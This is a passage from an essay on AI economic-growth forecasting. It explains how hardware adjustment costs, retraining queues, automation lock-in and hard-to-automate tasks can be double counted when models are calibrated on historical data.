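With a at one year and χ at 3, chosen here for illustration, the factor is 2.3 if annual purchases equal the existing stock and 7 if they are three times as large. *GATE* takes its starting price from Nvidia's H100 chip, at about $30,000 for a single unit. A small buyer pays that price during an industry-wide rush, so it probably already includes some of the cost of the rush. Multiplying it by 7 to predict the cost of the faster expansion would then count that part twice. If the industry was buying hardware equal to its existing stock every year when the price was recorded, the correct multiplier is 7/2.3, or about 3.

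Depreciation carries a similar risk. *GATE* assumes that the stock of computing power loses about 30% a year to physical wear and technological obsolescence. But an old chip doesn't slow down when a better one appears. The model already includes the better chip's greater computing power per dollar, so subtracting the old chip's calculations as well can count the same improvement twice. The subtraction is justified only to the extent that owners switch old chips off, for example because they need the electricity for new ones.

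For factories, buildings and other ordinary capital, *GATE* uses a gentler formula, which multiplies the cost per unit by 1 + a × x/2, where x is the fraction added to the capital stock in a year. If a is two years, an economy that adds 8% to its capital in a year pays 8% extra per unit, and one that adds 50% pays 50% extra. Historical data come from economies growing at close to the slower pace, so they already include a small adjustment cost. A model calibrated on them should therefore multiply costs at the faster pace by 1.5/1.08, or about 1.39.

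In *GATE*, usable computing power also levels off at 2 × 10^38 operations a year because computers release heat. This figure is based on 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth annually and equals the output of almost seven quadrillion H100 chips. The limit has never affected anyone, so no historical estimate includes this friction, but it would make no difference to a forecast of the next few years.

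### Queues for retraining

Labour markets may adjust more slowly than hardware supply. *Too fast to adjust*, by Levy Yeyati, assumes that AI eventually takes over 35% of all work and examines what changes if this happens faster. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve and is already a tenth complete at the start, so the rest displaces workers equal to 31.5% of the workforce.

Displaced workers join a queue for retraining and new jobs. A worker who doesn't have to compete for places needs a little under ten months on average. But the whole system can return at most a fixed number of people to work each year. If M is the number who return and U is the number in the queue, then

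M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

where Z is the yearly maximum. When the queue is short, M is about 1.26 × U, so most people get through within a year. When it is long, M approaches Z and adding more people only makes everyone wait longer. With a Z of 2.625% of the workforce, a queue containing about 10% of the workforce takes each person around four years.

The 2.625% is a scenario, not a measurement. Levy Yeyati sets it equal to peak yearly displacement on the slower of two paths, in which adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. On the faster path, that rise takes 4.4 years and displacement peaks at 8.75% of the workforce a year, more than three times what the system can absorb.

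Workers in the queue can leave the labour force for good, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring. They compare the value of leaving with the value of waiting. Waiting becomes less valuable as the queue grows and as retrained workers push down wages in the remaining jobs. Levy Yeyati uses two findings to set how readily workers leave. In a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers, about 8% had left the labour force, after adjusting for age. Earlier research found that ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits reduced the monthly chance of leaving from 9.3% to about 8.8%. Levy Yeyati assumes that a quarter of this response represents permanent exits.

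The rise in exits from 8% to 26% of displaced workers equals a rise from about 2.5% to 8% of the whole workforce. To make up for these exits and the longer waits, AI must eventually raise labour productivity by at least 12.0%. If free time after leaving work is valued at 58% of lost earnings, a gain of 7.2% is enough. The higher of the two OECD scenarios that Levy Yeyati uses for comparison, a gain of 9.4%, would justify the faster path only if free time is valued this way.

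The required productivity gain depends on how much work AI automates as well as how quickly. With the same capacity, the gain is 4.8% if AI takes over 25% of work and 17.4% if AI takes over 45%.

### Was the queue already in the data?

The survey doesn't report how long the queues were when 8% of displaced workers left. If the queues were short, 8% is the exit rate without crowding, and crowding should raise it. If they were long, crowding caused some of those exits, and a model that adds a crowding effect to the 8% counts crowding twice.

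Levy Yeyati tests this by refitting the exit rule under different assumptions about past crowding, each time so that it reproduces the 8%. The main version assumes that the slower path's peak displacement equals the system's capacity. The table also shows versions in which the data come from a system with twice or half that capacity. All three versions then compare the faster and slower paths at the same capacity of 2.625%.

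| Capacity behind the survey data | Gain needed to make up for lost output | Gain needed if free time has value |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% of the workforce a year | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| 2.625% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| 1.31% | 8.4% | 7.9% |

If the historical system was heavily crowded, the first threshold falls from 12.0% to 8.4%. In that case, only 8% of workers left despite long waits, so they must have been reluctant to leave, and the model predicts fewer exits when adoption speeds up. A forecaster who missed this would overstate the required gain by more than 40%.

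The second threshold rises, however, because workers who don't leave stay in the queue. This threshold includes only 42% of the loss from exits but all of the loss from waiting. Together, the two thresholds imply that exits account for about 0.9 percentage points of the 8.4, down from 8.1 of the original 12.0, and that waiting accounts for about 7.5 points, up from 3.8. Correcting the double count in one part of the model shifts much of the loss to another part, so the forecaster has to refit the whole model rather than just subtract the repeated exits.

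Another test lets retraining capacity grow by 5% a year. The required output gain is 10.5% if the exit rule is unchanged, and 10.7% if Levy Yeyati refits the rule so that the slower path still produces 8% exits. Extra capacity shortens the queues on the slower path, so an unchanged rule would presumably predict fewer exits than the survey found. Refitting matters much less here than in the previous test. The large uncertainty comes from not knowing how crowded the system was in the past, which can't be determined by refitting to the same 8%.

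The same problem explains why scarcer capacity doesn't always raise the gain required for acceleration. When free time is valued, the required gain rises from 3.4% to 9.0% as capacity falls from 5.25% to 1.31% of the workforce a year, then declines to 7.6% at 0.44%. When capacity is very scarce, many workers already leave on the slower path, so acceleration drives out fewer additional workers.

None of this slows AI adoption in the model, because Levy Yeyati chooses the speed in advance and calculates its consequences. Companies may have little reason to slow down on their own, because employers don't pay for the losses that displaced workers impose on other people in the queue. For a worker displaced at the peak of the slower path, that loss is worth 1.29 years of average earnings. Retraining queues are therefore a reason to expect less benefit from rapid adoption, but they would be a reason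 to expect slower adoption only if governments or voters responded to them.

### Lock-in and the cost of checking ideas

An economy that has automated many tasks can also become harder to change. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, represents this technological lock-in as a cost that grows with the share of tasks automated, z:

lock-in cost = γ × z^(η+1) / (η+1)

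γ sets the size of the lock-in cost, and η determines how quickly it rises. An imaginary planner automates tasks until the extra output from the next one equals its lock-in cost, γ × z^η. If η is 2, the lock-in cost of automating the second half of all tasks is seven times that of automating the first half. Data from an economy in the early stages of automation would therefore show only a small part of the eventual cost.

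Tritsaris simulates the model over a range of possible values and doesn't fit it to a particular economy, so the simulations don't double count historical frictions. A forecaster could double count by adding the lock-in cost to a model that already matches today's output, because that output already reflects what companies spend on maintaining and replacing automated systems. The forecaster can avoid this by either recalibrating the model with today's lock-in cost included or deducting only the increase over today's cost.

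The model separately accounts for the effort society spends on peer review, prototypes and regulatory compliance to find the good ideas. This effort grows as ideas accumulate. If it grows faster than new ideas arrive, knowledge eventually stops growing. More capable AI raises the level at which knowledge stops growing but doesn't remove the limit.

Researchers have always had to test ideas and discard most of them, so historical data on software progress already reflects this friction. A model calibrated on that data needs a separate deduction for it only if AI makes testing ideas harder than before.

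### Tasks that stay hard to automate

The best-known argument against explosive economic growth is that the tasks AI can't do will hold it back. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set it out in 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If tasks are hard to substitute for each other, making some of them almost free doesn't make the whole product almost free. A hospital with unlimited instant diagnoses still needs someone to perform the operations. Spending shifts to the tasks that remain slow and expensive, and improvements in the others add less and less to growth.

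The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, determines how strong this effect is. If σ is below 1 and machines do a share f of tasks in unlimited quantity, the economy's effective labour can't exceed

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

times its original level. This formula assumes that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks. If they can't move, the limit is lower by a factor of 1/(1 − f). *GATE* offers its users only these two extremes, with free movement as the default. The table uses its elasticity of 0.61.

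| Share of tasks automated | Limit if workers move freely | Limit if nobody can move |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times | 3.0 times |
| 90% | 370 times | 37 times |
| 99% | 130,000 times | 1,300 times |

Actual output could stay far below these limits, since AI labour is always limited and production also needs enough factories and land. *GATE* finds that the choice between the two extremes usually has only a modest effect on economic growth. But the version without movement already assumes that displaced workers never find a different kind of work, so a forecaster who chooses it shouldn't also deduct for retraining queues.

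Historical growth rates already include the effect of hard-to-automate tasks. Machines took over much of farming and weaving long ago, but teaching and nursing still needed people, and this held back total output. Someone who extrapolates a country's historical growth rate and then subtracts more for hard-to-automate tasks is counting their effect twice.

But the same growth rate also includes gains from continued automation. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year. The limit in the formula then rises by about 2% a year. If AI raises the pace of automation to 5% of the remaining tasks a year, the limit rises by about 10% a year, even though the elasticity is unchanged. If automation stopped, the limit would stop rising. Historical growth therefore reflects both the bottlenecks and the pace at which people removed them, and AI may change that pace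 a great deal.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, uses American history to calibrate a model with both the boost to growth from automation and the bottleneck from tasks that humans still do. Growth accelerates in the forecast, but slowly, because those tasks limit output even after machines have taken over most of the others. The model already includes this bottleneck through its low elasticity of substitution between tasks, so a reader who finds the forecast plausible shouldn't lower it again for the same reason. A reader who expects AI to automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did has a legitimate objection, since faster automation would give growth a larger boost.

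Davidson and Houlden, with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, concluded in 2026 that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks. This could happen, for example, if several technologies improve one another. Suppose AI does the research on both software and chips, and the amount of AI research grows in proportion to the efficiency of both. If each field has a return of 0.6, neither can accelerate alone, but they can accelerate together because each doubling of research produces 0.6 doublings in software and 0.6 in chips, or 1.2 in total.

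Bottlenecks can still prevent this. If they reduce both returns by more than a sixth, the total falls below 1. If AI can never do some tasks and the elasticity is below 1, growth also has to end at a finite limit, as in the table. But a limit of 370 times today's effective labour would still allow an enormous acceleration. So the disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI will take over the last tasks, which we can't determine from past growth.

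Unlike an economic growth rate, a return to research estimated from software efficiency reflects almost nothing about hospitals, shops or building sites, because those don't affect how much compute an AI system needs to reach a given score. A forecaster who starts from software data therefore has to add those sectors' bottlenecks to the model when forecasting economic output, but not when forecasting software progress alone.

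### Which forecasts each friction affects

Before applying any of these discounts, a forecaster should ask whether the friction was limiting progress when the data were collected, whether it grows with the size of AI or with its speed, and whether it slows AI research or only the use of AI. The table gives rough answers for a model calibrated on data from AI companies up to 2025.

| Friction | Did it limit progress in the data? | Grows with | Does it slow AI research? |
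|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce memory chips | Little | Size and speed | Yes, if the forecast needs more hardware |
| Local bans on data centres | Little | Size | Yes, if the forecast needs more hardware |
| Extra cost of building quickly | Partly; chip prices included some of it | Speed | Yes, if the forecast needs more hardware |
| Queues for retraining | Unknown, and not in data on software | Size and speed | No |
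| Lock-in of automated tasks | Partly, where companies had automated | Size | Mostly no |
| Human-only tasks outside research | Yes in economic growth, no in software efficiency | Share of other tasks automated | No |

The last column prevents a mistake that the other two may not. Suppose a forecaster reasonably expects slow retraining and hard-to-automate services to reduce the economic benefit of AI by 30%. Applying the same discount to a software return of 1.2 lowers it to 0.84 and turns a predicted acceleration into a slowdown. The software data never included these frictions, so the discount doesn't count them twice. It is still wrong, because a nurse's difficulty in retraining as an electrician doesn't make a training algorithm harder to improve.

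Slow adoption can still affect research indirectly by reducing its funding, since AI companies pay for staff and computers with revenue and with investment that depends on expected revenue. If disappointing sales cut the growth of research input from 1.1 to 0.8 a year while r is 1, software growth will eventually fall to 0.8. The forecaster should lower the growth of research input and leave r at 1. However, a software feedback loop that ran for six months on existing hardware could be over before lower sales had much effect on the research budget.
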